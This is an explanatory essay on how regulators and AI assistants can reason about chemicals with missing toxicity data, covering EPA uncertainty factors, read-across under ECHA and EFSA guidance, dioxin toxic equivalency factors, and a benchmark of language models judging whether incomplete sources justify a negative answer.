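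Congress considered changing the law in 2026. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would reword the "insufficient information" test that EPA must meet to order studies of chemicals. A Senate draft would substantially change how EPA reviews new chemicals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). Neither draft had become law by mid-November, when Aidala wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) that the outgoing Congress might renew EPA's authority to collect fees but was unlikely to change much else in the act.

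Even a completed evaluation can omit some routes of exposure. In its first ten evaluations of existing chemicals under the amended law, EPA skipped at least three routes of exposure for eight of the chemicals, on the grounds that other laws dealt with them. Rayasam and colleagues give the example of the solvent 1,4-dioxane. EPA left out drinking water because a different law covers it, but had set no national limit for 1,4-dioxane under that law. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026) describes a proposed rule that would again let EPA narrow its evaluations. An assistant that cites one of these evaluations needs to check whether it covers the exposure the user asked about.

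### Two numerical defaults

Regulators sometimes assign a number to missing data. EPA does this when it sets a reference dose, the daily amount that people can probably take in for a lifetime without appreciable risk. It starts with a dose from animal studies and divides it by a series of uncertainty factors. One factor, usually 10, allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. A third allows for gaps in the database. EPA typically sets it at 3 if either a two-generation reproduction study or a study of animals exposed before birth is missing, and at 10 if both are missing.

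Suppose a laboratory tests the lid's plasticiser on rats, and 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day does no harm. With a complete set of studies, the reference dose would be 30/(10 × 10), or 0.3 milligrams per kilogram. If nobody has run the two key studies, it drops to 0.03. The table adds further gaps one at a time.

| What is missing | Combined factor | Reference dose (mg per kg a day) |
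|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0.3 |
| Both key studies | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| Also any long-term study (a further factor of 3) | 3,000 | 0.01 |
| Also a harmless dose, because even 30 mg did some harm (a further factor of 10) | 30,000 | None |
| All toxicity studies | Cannot be calculated | None |

EPA lowers the reference dose as the gaps in the data grow, but the National Research Council committee explains that the agency sets no reference dose if the combined factor would have to exceed 3,000. There are good reasons not to publish a number based on so little data. But a user who sees a strict limit for a half-tested plasticiser and no limit for an untested one could easily conclude that the untested one is safer.

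Better data can justify smaller safety factors. For boron, EPA used measurements of how quickly the kidneys of pregnant rats and pregnant women clear the element, and cut the combined factor from 100 to 66. A scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worried that EPA might start dropping safety factors based on a "scrap of evidence". To address this sort of worry, the committee said EPA should abandon a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior", and should spell out in advance what evidence would show that.

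For substances with no toxicity studies at all, toxicologists can use the threshold of toxicological concern, a daily dose below which a substance is unlikely to do harm, judging by substances with broadly similar structures. Ian Munro and colleagues derived the best-known thresholds in 1996 from animal studies of 613 chemicals. They sorted the chemicals into three classes by structure and, for each class, found the dose at which 95% of the chemicals had no effect. They then divided this dose by 100, making the same allowance as above for differences between animals and people and for sensitive people.

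In the class whose structures suggest the greatest toxicity, that dose was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram a day. The threshold is therefore 0.0015 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 0.09 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram adult. Suppose the plasticiser belongs to this class, and 0.05 milligrams of it migrates into the leftovers someone eats each day. That is below the threshold, so harm is unlikely. If 0.5 milligrams migrated, we couldn't conclude from the threshold that harm was unlikely or that the plasticiser was harmful.

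The method needs an estimate of how much of the substance people swallow, which a product sheet is unlikely to give. The threshold for substances that may damage DNA is 600 times lower than the one above, and the method doesn't cover metals, dioxin-like compounds or chemicals that build up in the body. The European Food Safety Authority does not accept it in place of toxicity data that EU food law requires. A plasticiser below the threshold is still unassessed, though the product's owner has less reason to worry about it.

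### Do protective defaults overstate risk?

Critics have long complained that EPA greatly exaggerates risk by making a cautious assumption at every step. The arithmetic behind the complaint is sound. If three uncertainty factors are each large enough for 95% of chemicals, and they vary independently and by similar amounts (on a logarithmic scale, following a bell curve), their product is large enough for about 99.8% of chemicals. An agency that wanted 95% protection therefore gets considerably more, which may cost someone money.

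Defenders of EPA reply that some of its assumptions understate risk. The National Research Council committee lists several missing defaults that have this effect. EPA's standard method leaves out any cancer risk from exposure in the womb and assumes that, for many carcinogens, people of the same age are equally susceptible. The committee also cites evidence that risk estimates from animal studies generally agree with estimates from studies of people, and in several cases were not cautious for the population as a whole. EPA has estimated that adding up cautious estimates for mixtures of chemicals overstates the risk by a factor of two to five.

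These replies make a huge general overstatement look doubtful, but they don't settle how cautious a default should be, which is partly a question of values. The 1994 committee could not agree on an answer. One member, Adam Finkel, argued for "plausible conservatism", which means choosing, among scientifically respectable models, those unlikely to underestimate the risk badly. Two others, Roger McClellan and Warner North, thought EPA should simply follow the best current science. The 2009 committee observed that even a default that exactly balanced the two kinds of error would involve a value judgment.

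Caution can also backfire when people have to choose between risks. Fish contains some mercury, but overestimating the harm from it could persuade people to give up a nutritious food. Similarly, an assistant that assumes the worst about an untested plasticiser may lead its user to buy a box made with another untested one. The 2009 committee therefore advised EPA to apply the same defaults to all the chemicals it compares, and to show how much its conclusions depend on those defaults.

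I think applying defaults consistently matters more than getting the degree of caution exactly right. The worst combination is to assign a cautious risk estimate to every tested substance and zero risk to every untested one, because this makes testing a substance appear to make it dangerous.

### What an assistant can borrow

An assistant could record "unassessed" separately from "safety supported" for each harm. The final answer has to include any "unassessed" entry, whereas the totals left out EPA's "inadequate information" label.

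If the assistant gives advice, it could state the default assumption behind it, for example that the plasticiser is about as likely to be harmful as the tested members of its chemical family. A user with a baby might want a more cautious assumption, but can only ask for one if they know which one the assistant made. The National Research Council committee also discouraged EPA from routinely adding that a risk "may be as small as zero" without evidence that made this plausible. An assistant should likewise avoid ending every answer about an untested chemical by saying that it may well be harmless.

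Naming the missing study is more useful than saying that data are limited. A pregnant user who reads "Nobody has published a study of its effects on reproduction" can tell whether the gap matters to her, and anyone who comes back a year later knows what to look for.

But EPA can order a manufacturer to run a test and restrict the chemical until the results arrive, whereas an assistant can only describe the gap and leave the user to decide about the box. A regulator may also have studies that nobody else can see. Perkins reports that EPA blacked out much of the paperwork on the two semiconductor chemicals, so outsiders can't even be sure whether they are PFAS. An assistant that searches public sources and finds no toxicity study of the plasticiser can say only that it found no public one.

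## Judging an untested substance by its tested relatives

An assistant that finds no toxicity study of the plasticiser in the lid will still find studies of its two congeners. A toxicologist would use those studies to try to predict the plasticiser's effects, a method called read-across. European regulators call the tested relative the source substance and the untested one the target.

A relative's test result is useful, but usually less so than a direct test. Take the 1,000 plasticisers again, of which 200 can damage the liver. Suppose each has one close relative, and accurate tests have found 200 of these relatives harmful. Suppose also that 120 of the harmful plasticisers have a harmful relative. A plasticiser with a harmful relative then has a 60% chance of being harmful. Of the 800 plasticisers with a harmless relative, 80 are harmful, so a clean result for the relative lowers the chance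 of harm from 20% to 10%. A clean result for the plasticiser itself lowered it to 5%, even though that test missed a fifth of the harmful plasticisers.

Nobody knows how often the two chemicals in a real pair would give the same test results. Read-across is mostly an argument that a particular untested chemical should have the same result as its tested relative for a particular harm.

### How the European Chemicals Agency judges the argument

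When a company uses read-across to register a chemical under REACH, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can check the argument. ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) describes how the agency's experts decide whether to accept the prediction. They start by checking that they know exactly what both substances are, including any impurities, which can greatly affect toxicity.

The company then has to state a hypothesis about one property. The two molecules must have similar structures, but the company must also explain how their shared features lead to the effect, and why their differences either don't matter or change the effect in a regular way. A hypothesis about skin irritation doesn't cover effects on reproduction, which need their own hypothesis.

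One hypothesis is that the body turns both substances into the same compound. For the lid, the gut might quickly split both the plasticiser and its congener, releasing the same acid from each, and that acid might be what damages the liver. This works only if the other fragments have no effect and hardly any unsplit plasticiser gets into the blood. Another hypothesis is that the two substances stay different but act on the body in the same way, for instance by binding to the same receptor (a protein that responds to particular molecules).

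Measurements of how the body absorbs and breaks down each substance are often valuable evidence. Computer predictions and tests on cells can strengthen a case but usually aren't enough on their own. ECHA gives special weight to any study of the target itself, even a limited one. If a company wants to predict harm to the fetus, for example, a short screening study of the target's effects on reproduction helps a great deal. The study of the relative also has to be as good as the study it replaces.

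Finally, ECHA's experts look for bias in the choice of relatives. A company that wanted its substance to look safe could pick the one harmless chemical out of ten similar ones. The experts check which other relatives the company considered, why it rejected them and whether their results would change the prediction. If the chosen relative has several studies, they also check that the company used the one that gives the most cause for concern.

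The experts score each point from 1 to 5:

| Score | Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Acceptable, high confidence | No reservations |
| 4 | Acceptable, medium confidence | Minor reservations |
| 3 | Acceptable, just sufficient confidence | Notable reservations |
| 2 | Not acceptable in its current form | A better explanation or more evidence might fix it |
| 1 | Not acceptable | A major flaw that more evidence probably won't fix |

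In general, every point must score at least 3. Suppose the case for the lid gets 5 for the identity of the substances, 5 for the structural argument, 5 for the quality of the study and 2 for bias. The case fails even though its average is 4.25. This seems right, because even an excellent study can't make up for a badly chosen relative.

According to *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* (2025), ECHA accepted 49% of the read-across hypotheses it considered alongside companies' testing proposals between 2008 and August 2023. It accepted about 62% of those based on a group of chemicals but only 39% of those based on individual relatives. The acceptance rate was above 75% when the structures were very similar and about 31% when they were less similar. These figures measure how often companies persuaded ECHA, not how often their predictions were correct, since a rejected prediction may have been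 true but badly argued.

### Why harmlessness is harder to predict

When a relative damages the liver, toxicologists can look for the cause and check whether the untested substance shares it. There is usually no mechanism to look for if the relative has no effect. ECHA accepts predictions of no effect in principle and assesses them on the same criteria as predictions of harm, but the company has to explain the absence of an effect in some other way. It can argue that the substance never reaches the organ, or that it reaches the organ without interacting with it harmfully.

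Evidence that the gut barely absorbs the lid's plasticiser would support the first of these explanations in the case of liver damage, but it would be little help in judging whether the plasticiser irritates the gut itself. Without such an explanation, a study that found no harm from a related compound would not be enough, because the plasticiser might do harm through the part that differs.

Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance on the use of read-across for chemical safety assessment in food*, written for EFSA, explicitly set a higher standard for predicting safety than for predicting hazard. A weaker argument may be enough to predict hazard, since a regulator who acts on it errs on the side of caution. They also warn against treating "unlike any known toxic substance" as "like substances known to be harmless". When a chemical's well-studied relatives have all passed good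 tests, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the toxicity they were tested for. But a chemical may resemble nothing on a list of toxic chemicals because nobody has tested anything like it.

### What EFSA's guidance changes

ECHA wrote its framework mainly for experts who assess a finished argument. Bennekou and colleagues also explain how to build one, in seven steps from defining the problem to reporting the conclusion. Their guidance covers chemicals in food, including those that migrate from packaging.

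The largest change is in how assessors handle uncertainty. They have to decide at the start how much they can tolerate for the decision at hand, and would normally tolerate less when judging whether a chemical is safe to use than when choosing which chemicals to investigate first. They then rate the uncertainty at each step as low, moderate or high, and use probabilities where they can. If the total exceeds the limit, they look for more evidence, and if that doesn't help, somebody may have to test the target chemical. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to accept the uncertainty just because the answer is convenient.

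The conclusion has to name the target, the source and the property, give the overall uncertainty, and state whether that uncertainty is within the limit. "Similar plasticisers appear safe" would meet almost none of these requirements.

Bennekou and colleagues prefer to use several tested relatives rather than one, especially if the untested substance falls between them. If the two tested congeners have side chains of four and eight carbon atoms and the plasticiser's has six, a prediction for the plasticiser is more reliable than if its chain had twelve. Even then, a small change in a molecule sometimes causes a large change in toxicity, which chemists call an activity cliff. Two molecules that a computer scores as very similar can therefore differ greatly in toxicity.

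The guidance allows poor evidence when there is nothing better. For a contaminant, for instance, EFSA may have no company to ask for tests, and it may then tolerate moderate or even high uncertainty. An assistant can almost never request tests either, and it can still give a rough answer if it makes clear that the answer is rough. For regulated products, however, read-across may not be acceptable as a substitute for data that the law requires.

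### Putting numbers on relatives: dioxins

Toxicologists have quantified these comparisons for dioxins and two related families, furans and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs). Dioxins are by-products of burning and some industrial processes, and manufacturers once used PCBs in electrical equipment. There are 75 chlorinated dioxins, 135 chlorinated furans and 209 PCBs. Kimura (2025) explains in *The Aryl Hydrocarbon Receptor in Neurotoxicity* that most if not all of the toxic effects of dioxins and dioxin-like PCBs come from activating one receptor, the aryl hydrocarbon receptor.

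A shared mechanism makes it possible to express each congener's toxicity as a fraction of that of TCDD, the most toxic dioxin. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes these fractions, called toxic equivalency factors (TEFs), for 29 congeners. To estimate the toxicity of a mixture, a laboratory multiplies the concentration of each congener by its factor and adds up the results:

toxic equivalents = sum of (concentration × TEF)

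The table uses a mixture from a worked example by EPA, with concentrations in parts per trillion. EPA used older factors, which give a total of 27. Eurofins' *WHO reassessment of toxicity ratios of toxic PCDD/F and DL-PCB congeners* (2024) lists the later factors.

| Congener | Concentration | With 1998 factors | With 2005 factors | With 2022 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCDD | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
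| 2,3,4,7,8-pentachlorodibenzofuran | 30 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 30 × 0.3 = 9 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 |
| PCB 126 | 20 | 20 × 0.1 = 2 | 20 × 0.1 = 2 | 20 × 0.05 = 1 |
| Total toxic equivalents | | 27 | 21 | 14 |

The mixture is the same in every column, but its estimated toxicity has almost halved, so an assistant that quotes such a total has to say which factors it used. The 2022 factors are WHO's current ones, but *Ten-Year Surveillance of PCDDs/Fs and PCBs in Food and Feed from Central Italy*, which covers 2016 to 2025, reports that EU food law still relied on the 2005 set.

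Unlike the plasticiser, most of these congeners have had some testing. Researchers have compared them directly with TCDD, usually in rodents or in cells. The factors extend the rest of TCDD's toxicology to them, including long-term effects that nobody has studied for every congener.

Researchers have also checked some of the predictions by giving rats mixtures of dioxin-like compounds and comparing the effects with those predicted from the 1998 factors. In one experiment described in *The 2005 World Health Organization Reevaluation of Human and Mammalian Toxic Equivalency* (Van den Berg, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2006), the effect of a mixture of nine compounds on the rats' reproductive development was within a factor of two of the prediction. In another, which measured loss of vitamin A from the liver, the prediction was too high by about a factor of two. Van den Berg and colleagues found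 this accuracy somewhat surprising, because each of the 1998 factors was uncertain by about tenfold.

This is good evidence for read-across between chemicals that share a well-understood mechanism, at least in rats, but people may differ. TCDD generally binds to the human receptor about a tenth as strongly as to the receptor of the more sensitive rodents, and in some human cells PCB 126 is 10 to 100 times weaker, relative to TCDD, than its factor implies. DeVito, Bokkers and colleagues explain in *The 2022 world health organization reevaluation of human and mammalian toxic equivalency* that the WHO panel considered such results but did not lower the factor, because the cell studies had measured the production of an enzyme and the panel saw too little evidence that this enzyme causes harm in people.

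The panel derived most of the 2022 factors from a statistical model of a database almost twice the size of the previous one. Data for eight PCBs were sparse and inconsistent, so the panel kept their 2005 factor of 0.00003, which the earlier panel had assigned to them as a class. Someone who looks up one of these PCBs finds a precise-looking number in the same column as the others, with nothing to show how much weaker its evidence is.

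New factors can also change the apparent risk from food. EFSA's *PLS*, a plain-language summary of its 2026 dioxin assessment, reports that switching to the 2022 factors cut Europeans' estimated exposure by 27–35%. EFSA also lowered the tolerable weekly intake to 0.6 picograms of toxic equivalents per kilogram of body weight, and average exposure in every age group was still above it. EFSA was about 95% certain that the tolerable intake is no lower than 0.6, and 99–100% certain that average adult exposure exceeds it.

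### Congeners without a factor

The other 390 congeners have no factor, so they add nothing to the total. This is reasonable for many of them. To receive a factor, a compound must have a structure related to the dioxins, bind to the receptor, produce toxic effects through it, persist in the environment and build up in the food chain. A PCB that doesn't activate the receptor has no dioxin-like toxicity to count, though it may do harm in other ways. *Mixture Effects of Metals, PCBs, Dioxins, and Furans on Liver Function* therefore analysed PCBs without factors separately.

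For others, the reason is missing data. Brominated dioxins and furans have bromine where the chlorinated ones have chlorine. They come partly from the manufacture of flame retardants, and regulators neither limit them in food nor routinely look for them. *Brominated Dioxins in Egg, Broiler, and Feed Additives* (Dirks, Gerssen and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affected tests on eggs and chicken meat that Dutch inspectors had collected for routine monitoring. The laboratory screened the fat with rat liver cells that produce a light-emitting enzyme when something activates the dioxin receptor. Some samples gave a signal strong enough to suggest dioxin levels well above the legal limit, but chemical analysis of the 29 listed congeners found no elevated levels.

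The cell test was the laboratory's only reason to run a broader analysis, which identified a brominated furan in both the eggs and the meat. The furan had probably come from an additive in the chickens' feed, such as lysine.

An expert panel from WHO and the United Nations Environment Programme had already found too few data from mammals to give brominated dioxins their own factors. It recommended using those of their chlorinated counterparts, a simple case of read-across. Kimura lists an interim factor of 0.1 for the brominated furan found in the eggs. If a gram of fat contained 10 picograms of this furan, it would count as 1 picogram of toxic equivalents under the interim factor, but as zero in the official total.

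Under EU rules, a laboratory that looks for a listed congener and can't detect it must enter the smallest amount its equipment could have measured reliably, but it in effect enters zero for any unlisted congener, however much is present. This is another missing default of the kind the National Research Council found at EPA.

### Parabens and bisphenols

Regulators have also used a tested relative to identify a hazard. The EU had already listed the preservative butylparaben as a substance of very high concern because it disrupts hormones, but there were few studies of isobutylparaben, another preservative in the paraben family. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Analyses of case examples* describes how assessors filled the gap. They compared structures, breakdown products and hormonal activity across six parabens and found consistent trends. Tests on cells and animals showed that butylparaben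 and isobutylparaben mimic oestrogen to a similar degree. The assessors then predicted that isobutylparaben, like butylparaben, would reduce sperm quality in male rats exposed around the time of birth.

The Nordic analysis treats the case as two different substances acting in the same way. It could have argued instead that the body turns both parabens into the same acid, but studies disagreed about whether that acid affects hormones. Newborn rats also seem to break down butylparaben slowly, so the intact molecule may matter more than the acid. The analysis scores its argument on nine of ECHA's points and gives "high confidence" for eight. The ninth gets "medium confidence" because not every animal study had measured which compounds were in the body.

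EU regulators accepted the read-across argument and listed isobutylparaben too. The case doesn't confirm the prediction, though, because it includes no later study of sperm quality in rats given isobutylparaben. The dioxin mixtures are better evidence that tested relatives can be a good guide to an untested substance's effects.

When manufacturers replace a substance with a relative that nobody has studied properly, the replacement can turn out to have similar effects, as happened with bisphenols. Bisphenol A, which is used in hard plastics and was also used to coat till receipts, can mimic oestrogen. The EU banned it from plastic baby bottles in 2011 and restricted it in receipt paper from 2020. Many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, which has the same two phenol groups (rings of carbon with an oxygen and a hydrogen attached) joined by a different bridge. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and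 Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies of bisphenol S and another substitute, bisphenol F. Most of the studies found hormonal activity of the same order of magnitude as bisphenol A's. In January 2023 the EU listed bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern because it is toxic to reproduction and disrupts hormones.

Bisphenol A's phenol groups help it bind to oestrogen receptors, and bisphenol S has them too, so toxicologists had an obvious hypothesis to test before manufacturers switched from one to the other. Read-across would have given manufacturers a reason to test bisphenol S first, though it would not have proved that bisphenol S was harmful. Products containing bisphenol S could truthfully be labelled "BPA-free", which shoppers could easily take to mean that the safety problem had been solved.

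Grouping chemicals before manufacturers switch between them might prevent some of these substitutions. The Nordic Council of Ministers also describes a Danish project that defined a category of 61 small brominated alcohols, some of them flame retardants. Only 25 had a registry number that researchers could use to search the literature, and the search found relevant results for just three, all of which caused cancer in several organs. The project did not predict the same for the rest, but it gave regulators a reason to suspect dozens of chemicals for which a search by name would have found nothing.

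### Answering by analogy about the lid

When an assistant uses a relative to answer a question about the plasticiser, it should name the relative and the property, explain why the resemblance matters for that property, and say what would break the comparison. Suppose one congener reduced sperm production in rats, and the gut splits both substances into the same acid. A reasonable answer might be:

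"I found no study of this plasticiser's effects on reproduction. A close relative reduced sperm production in rats, probably because of an acid that forms when the gut breaks it down. This plasticiser forms the same acid, so it may well have the same effect. The comparison would fail if much less of the acid reached the blood from this plasticiser, and I found no measurements of how much does."

A toxicologist could check or correct each sentence. "Related chemicals have raised concerns" leaves out the related chemical, the effect and the reason for the comparison, so a reader can't tell whether the chemicals are closely related or only share a name.

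If neither relative damaged the liver in tests, the assistant should answer more cautiously. It can report that result, the doses tested, and that nobody has tested the plasticiser itself. To call liver damage unlikely, it needs an argument about how the plasticiser is absorbed or interacts with the body, or a larger group of well-studied, harmless relatives with the plasticiser in the middle of the group. In either case, the assistant should note the prediction beside the plasticiser's "unassessed" entry without replacing it.

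ECHA's check for bias matters even more for an assistant than for a company, because an assistant can be biased even when it has no stake in the result. A search tends to return the relative most written about, which may not be the most similar one. If one relative is harmless and another is toxic, an assistant that retrieves only the harmless one will falsely reassure the user. It should search for other relatives, report results that disagree, and explain why it relies on one rather than another. If it can't explain why the resemblance matters, which is equivalent to a score of 2, it should report the relatives' results without making a prediction.

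Some specialised software already does part of this work, including two methods mentioned in *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, Generalized Read-Across (GenRA) and quantitative RASAR. A chatbot working from its training and a few web pages can't be assumed to match their accuracy. An assistant with access to such a tool could use it to find candidate relatives more systematically. But Bennekou and colleagues still want an expert to make the final choice, partly because software can miss the small structural change that makes one relative toxic and another harmless.

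## Checking whether the sources cover the question

Predicting the plasticiser's effects from related compounds is mainly useful when nobody has studied the plasticiser itself. An assistant usually infers this when its search finds no such study. It can safely do so only with full source coverage, meaning that the sources include everything the question asks about.

Suppose the owner of the box asks two questions. The first is whether the plasticiser is among five phthalates named in a particular EU regulation. The assistant reads all five names in the regulation and doesn't find the plasticiser, so the answer is no. The second is whether anyone has studied the plasticiser's effects on reproduction. The assistant reads the first 20 search results and finds no study, but the 21st might be one, so it doesn't know the answer.

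Answering "no" to the question about studies would be over-closure, treating sources as complete when they aren't. Answering "I can't tell" to the question about the regulation would be under-closure, the opposite error. Under-closure is also harmful, because if an assistant says "unknown" regardless of what it has read, its users can't recognise a real gap.

Coverage does for a search what the detection rate does for a toxicity test.

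### Closed and open worlds

Database researchers have two standard ways to treat a statement that a database doesn't contain. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, and the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small database that lists Marie Curie's citizenship as Polish. If someone asks whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". The "no" happens to be right, but the closed-world assumption would also give "no" for French citizenship, which she did hold.

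The closed-world assumption suits a company's staff database, because the company knows whom it employs, but it suits few databases compiled from the web. The open-world assumption avoids false denials, but only by never answering "no". Razniewski and colleagues consider both too extreme and describe a compromise, the partial-closed world, in which some parts of a database count as complete and others don't.

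Completeness statements mark the complete parts. Each one picks out a kind of fact, such as the names of the students Curie supervised, and asserts that

matching facts in the database = matching facts in reality

If a database lists everyone Marie Curie supervised and Louis de Broglie isn't on the list, then Curie didn't supervise him. The same database might have only a few of her awards, so an award's absence wouldn't show that she didn't win it. Knowing the total number of awards also lets us measure how complete the list is. If Curie won 37 awards and the database lists two, its recall for her awards, the share of true facts it contains, is 2/37, or about 5%.

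When a source doesn't say whether its list is complete, one possible rule is to assume that if it lists one item of a kind, it lists them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that this often holds. It works well for birthplaces, since everyone has exactly one, but it would be a bad rule for toxicity studies, because a page that describes one skin test may not mention the others.

Another option is to estimate coverage. Razniewski and colleagues describe how biologists do this for fish in a pond. A biologist catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. If 40% of the next day's catch is marked, the seven were probably about 40% of the fish, so the pond holds roughly 17.

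An assistant could adapt this to check its literature search, using a well-studied congener of the plasticiser. Suppose one index returns 20 toxicity studies of the congener and a second returns ten. If eight of those ten are also in the first index, the first seems to contain about 80% of all the studies, which would make 25 in total. A search of the first index would then have perhaps an 80% chance of finding a study of the plasticiser, if one existed. The true chance is probably lower, because both indexes are likely to miss the same unpublished company reports, and studies of an obscure chemical may be harder to find than studies of a well-known one.

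### A test with matched pairs

A database can store a completeness statement in a separate field, but an assistant has to work out coverage from ordinary language. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, built a benchmark called CROWN-QA to test whether models can do this. In every example, the item in question is missing from the evidence shown. The model has to choose between "certified negative", meaning that the evidence justifies a "no", and "unknown". A "no" is correct only if

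1. the evidence is complete for the scope it covers, and
2. that scope contains the whole scope of the question.

The main part of the benchmark is 2,500 matched pairs of examples. The two examples in a pair have the same question and listed facts, and differ only in what the text implies about coverage. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper whose title contains "structured prompt plans", and the evidence lists three other titles. The answer is no when the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, and unknown when they come from the "highlights digest". A model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" gets half of the examples right, but never both in a pair. This is the main difference from tests such as AbstentionBench, which measure whether a model declines questions it can't answer.

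In half of the pairs, the incomplete version gives only part of what the question asks about, as the digest does. In the other half, it gives complete evidence for the wrong scope, such as a full index of a conference's main track when the question asks about all tracks.

Min and colleagues also varied how the text conveys coverage. Some examples say outright that a list is complete, and some paraphrase this with phrases like "the official registry of all" items of a certain type. Others leave the model to infer it from the type of source, as with the master index and the digest. The fourth kind mentions a complete source as a decoy, but this doesn't make the displayed evidence complete.

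The table gives the rates of over-closure and under-closure for three models under seven prompts. The plain prompt asks only whether the missing item justifies a negative answer. "Rule" means the prompt also explains when a negative answer is justified.

| Prompt (over-closure / under-closure, %) | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
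| Rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, with "unknown" if unsure | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, with a second look | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Certificate, with step-by-step reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

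With the plain prompt, all three models made more over-closure errors than under-closure errors. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when unsure cut its over-closure from 26.9% with the rule alone to 13.0%, but raised its under-closure from 13.2% to 30.6%. The instruction made Qwen say "unknown" more often without making it much better at telling when "unknown" was right. Step-by-step reasoning helped more overall, although most of the benefit for Qwen and Haiku came from lower under-closure.

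Half of the examples in these pairs have complete sources, which is probably far more than an assistant meets when it searches the web for an obscure chemical. Suppose Haiku made errors at the same rates on 100 questions, only ten of which had complete sources. With the plain prompt it would give about 37 unjustified "no" answers and nine justified ones, so four out of five would be unjustified. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning there would be about 11 unjustified and nine justified, so more than half would still be unjustified. (Some of the unjustified answers would be true by luck.)

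### Implied gaps are the hard part

Most of the over-closure came from partial evidence rather than evidence with a mismatched scope. With the plain prompt, Haiku answered "no" to both members of 67.9% of pairs with partial evidence, but only 13.3% of pairs with a mismatched scope.

The models did worst when they had to infer completeness from the type of source. In the four main conditions (plain, rule, rule with reasoning, and certificate), they accepted the complete version 82.4% to 100% of the time. They recognised the partial version in at most 27.9% of cases, and Gemma often recognised none. In the rule with reasoning condition, Haiku got both versions right in every pair that stated coverage, but in only 15.1% of the pairs that implied it.

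One of the other prompts, which had Qwen review its answer, raised the best accuracy on implied partial sources to 57.7%, but accuracy on implied complete ones dropped to 53.8%. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

This matters for the lid because web pages rarely list what they leave out. A title like "product overview" or "safety highlights" only implies that the page is incomplete, and a small model will often treat the page as a full record.

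### Drug labels and conference proceedings

Artificial pairs give tight control, but real documents are longer and messier. Min and colleagues therefore built 533 sets of three examples from real drug labels and real conference proceedings. One question asks whether Section 5 of the label for the drug atropine, "Warnings and Precautions", contains the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The phrase appears in none of the three extracts that the model may see:

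- the whole of Section 5, which justifies a "no"
- one complete subsection, on raised blood pressure, which doesn't
- the label's "Highlights", which include a warning that they don't contain all the information needed to use the drug, and so don't justify a "no" either

The proceedings sets are similar. The question covers two collections of papers, and the model gets all the titles from both, all the titles from one, or only some titles from the two. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers.

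| Model and prompt | Label: full section | Label: one subsection | Label: Highlights | Papers: both collections | Papers: one collection | Papers: some titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain | 24.7 | 100 | 100 | 35.0 | 93.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen, certificate | 71.5 | 98.5 | 100 | 93.2 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Haiku, plain | 86.5 | 41.2 | 18.7 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Haiku, certificate | 91.4 | 100 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 100 | 12.0 |
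| Gemma, plain | 99.3 | 10.5 | 99.3 | 97.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, certificate | 97.8 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 98.9 | 1.9 |

With the plain prompt, Haiku answered "no" based on the Highlights about four times in five, despite the warning. Qwen made the opposite error with the labels, answering "unknown" for about three-quarters of the full sections even though it had the whole text.

The certificate prompt largely fixed Haiku's and Gemma's errors on drug labels, where headings and warnings show what an extract covers. It barely helped them with incomplete lists of titles, which look much like complete ones. Qwen did far better on those lists, so not all small models have this weakness, but its accuracy on the full sections was still only 71.5%.

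The label questions are narrower than they may look. A "no" about the phrase "Impaired Renal Function" doesn't mean that atropine is safe for people with kidney disease, because a warning could be worded differently or appear in another section of the label.

### What the certificate does

The certificate prompt doesn't ask the model for an answer. It asks for three things:

1. the scope of the question, including the entity, period, property and collection it asks about
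2. the scope of the evidence, and whether its coverage is complete, partial or unspecified
3. a verdict, true or false, on whether the evidence is complete for the whole question

A fixed rule then turns "true" into "no" and "false" into "unknown". Compared with stating the rule, using the certificate on the matched pairs left Haiku's over-closure unchanged and cut its under-closure from 19.6% to 11.0%, but raised Gemma's over-closure from 44.6% to 55.6%.

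It also lets someone see where a mistake began. Min and colleagues recorded the first wrong field in each incorrect certificate. It was the scope of the evidence in 45.4% of Haiku's errors, 50.1% of Qwen's and 72.0% of Gemma's. The scope of the question was the first wrong field in about a quarter of each model's errors. The remaining certificates described both scopes adequately but drew the wrong conclusion. These made up 30.7% of Haiku's errors but only 1.3% of Gemma's. Gemma's logic was therefore mostly fine, but it started from the false premise that a partial source was complete.

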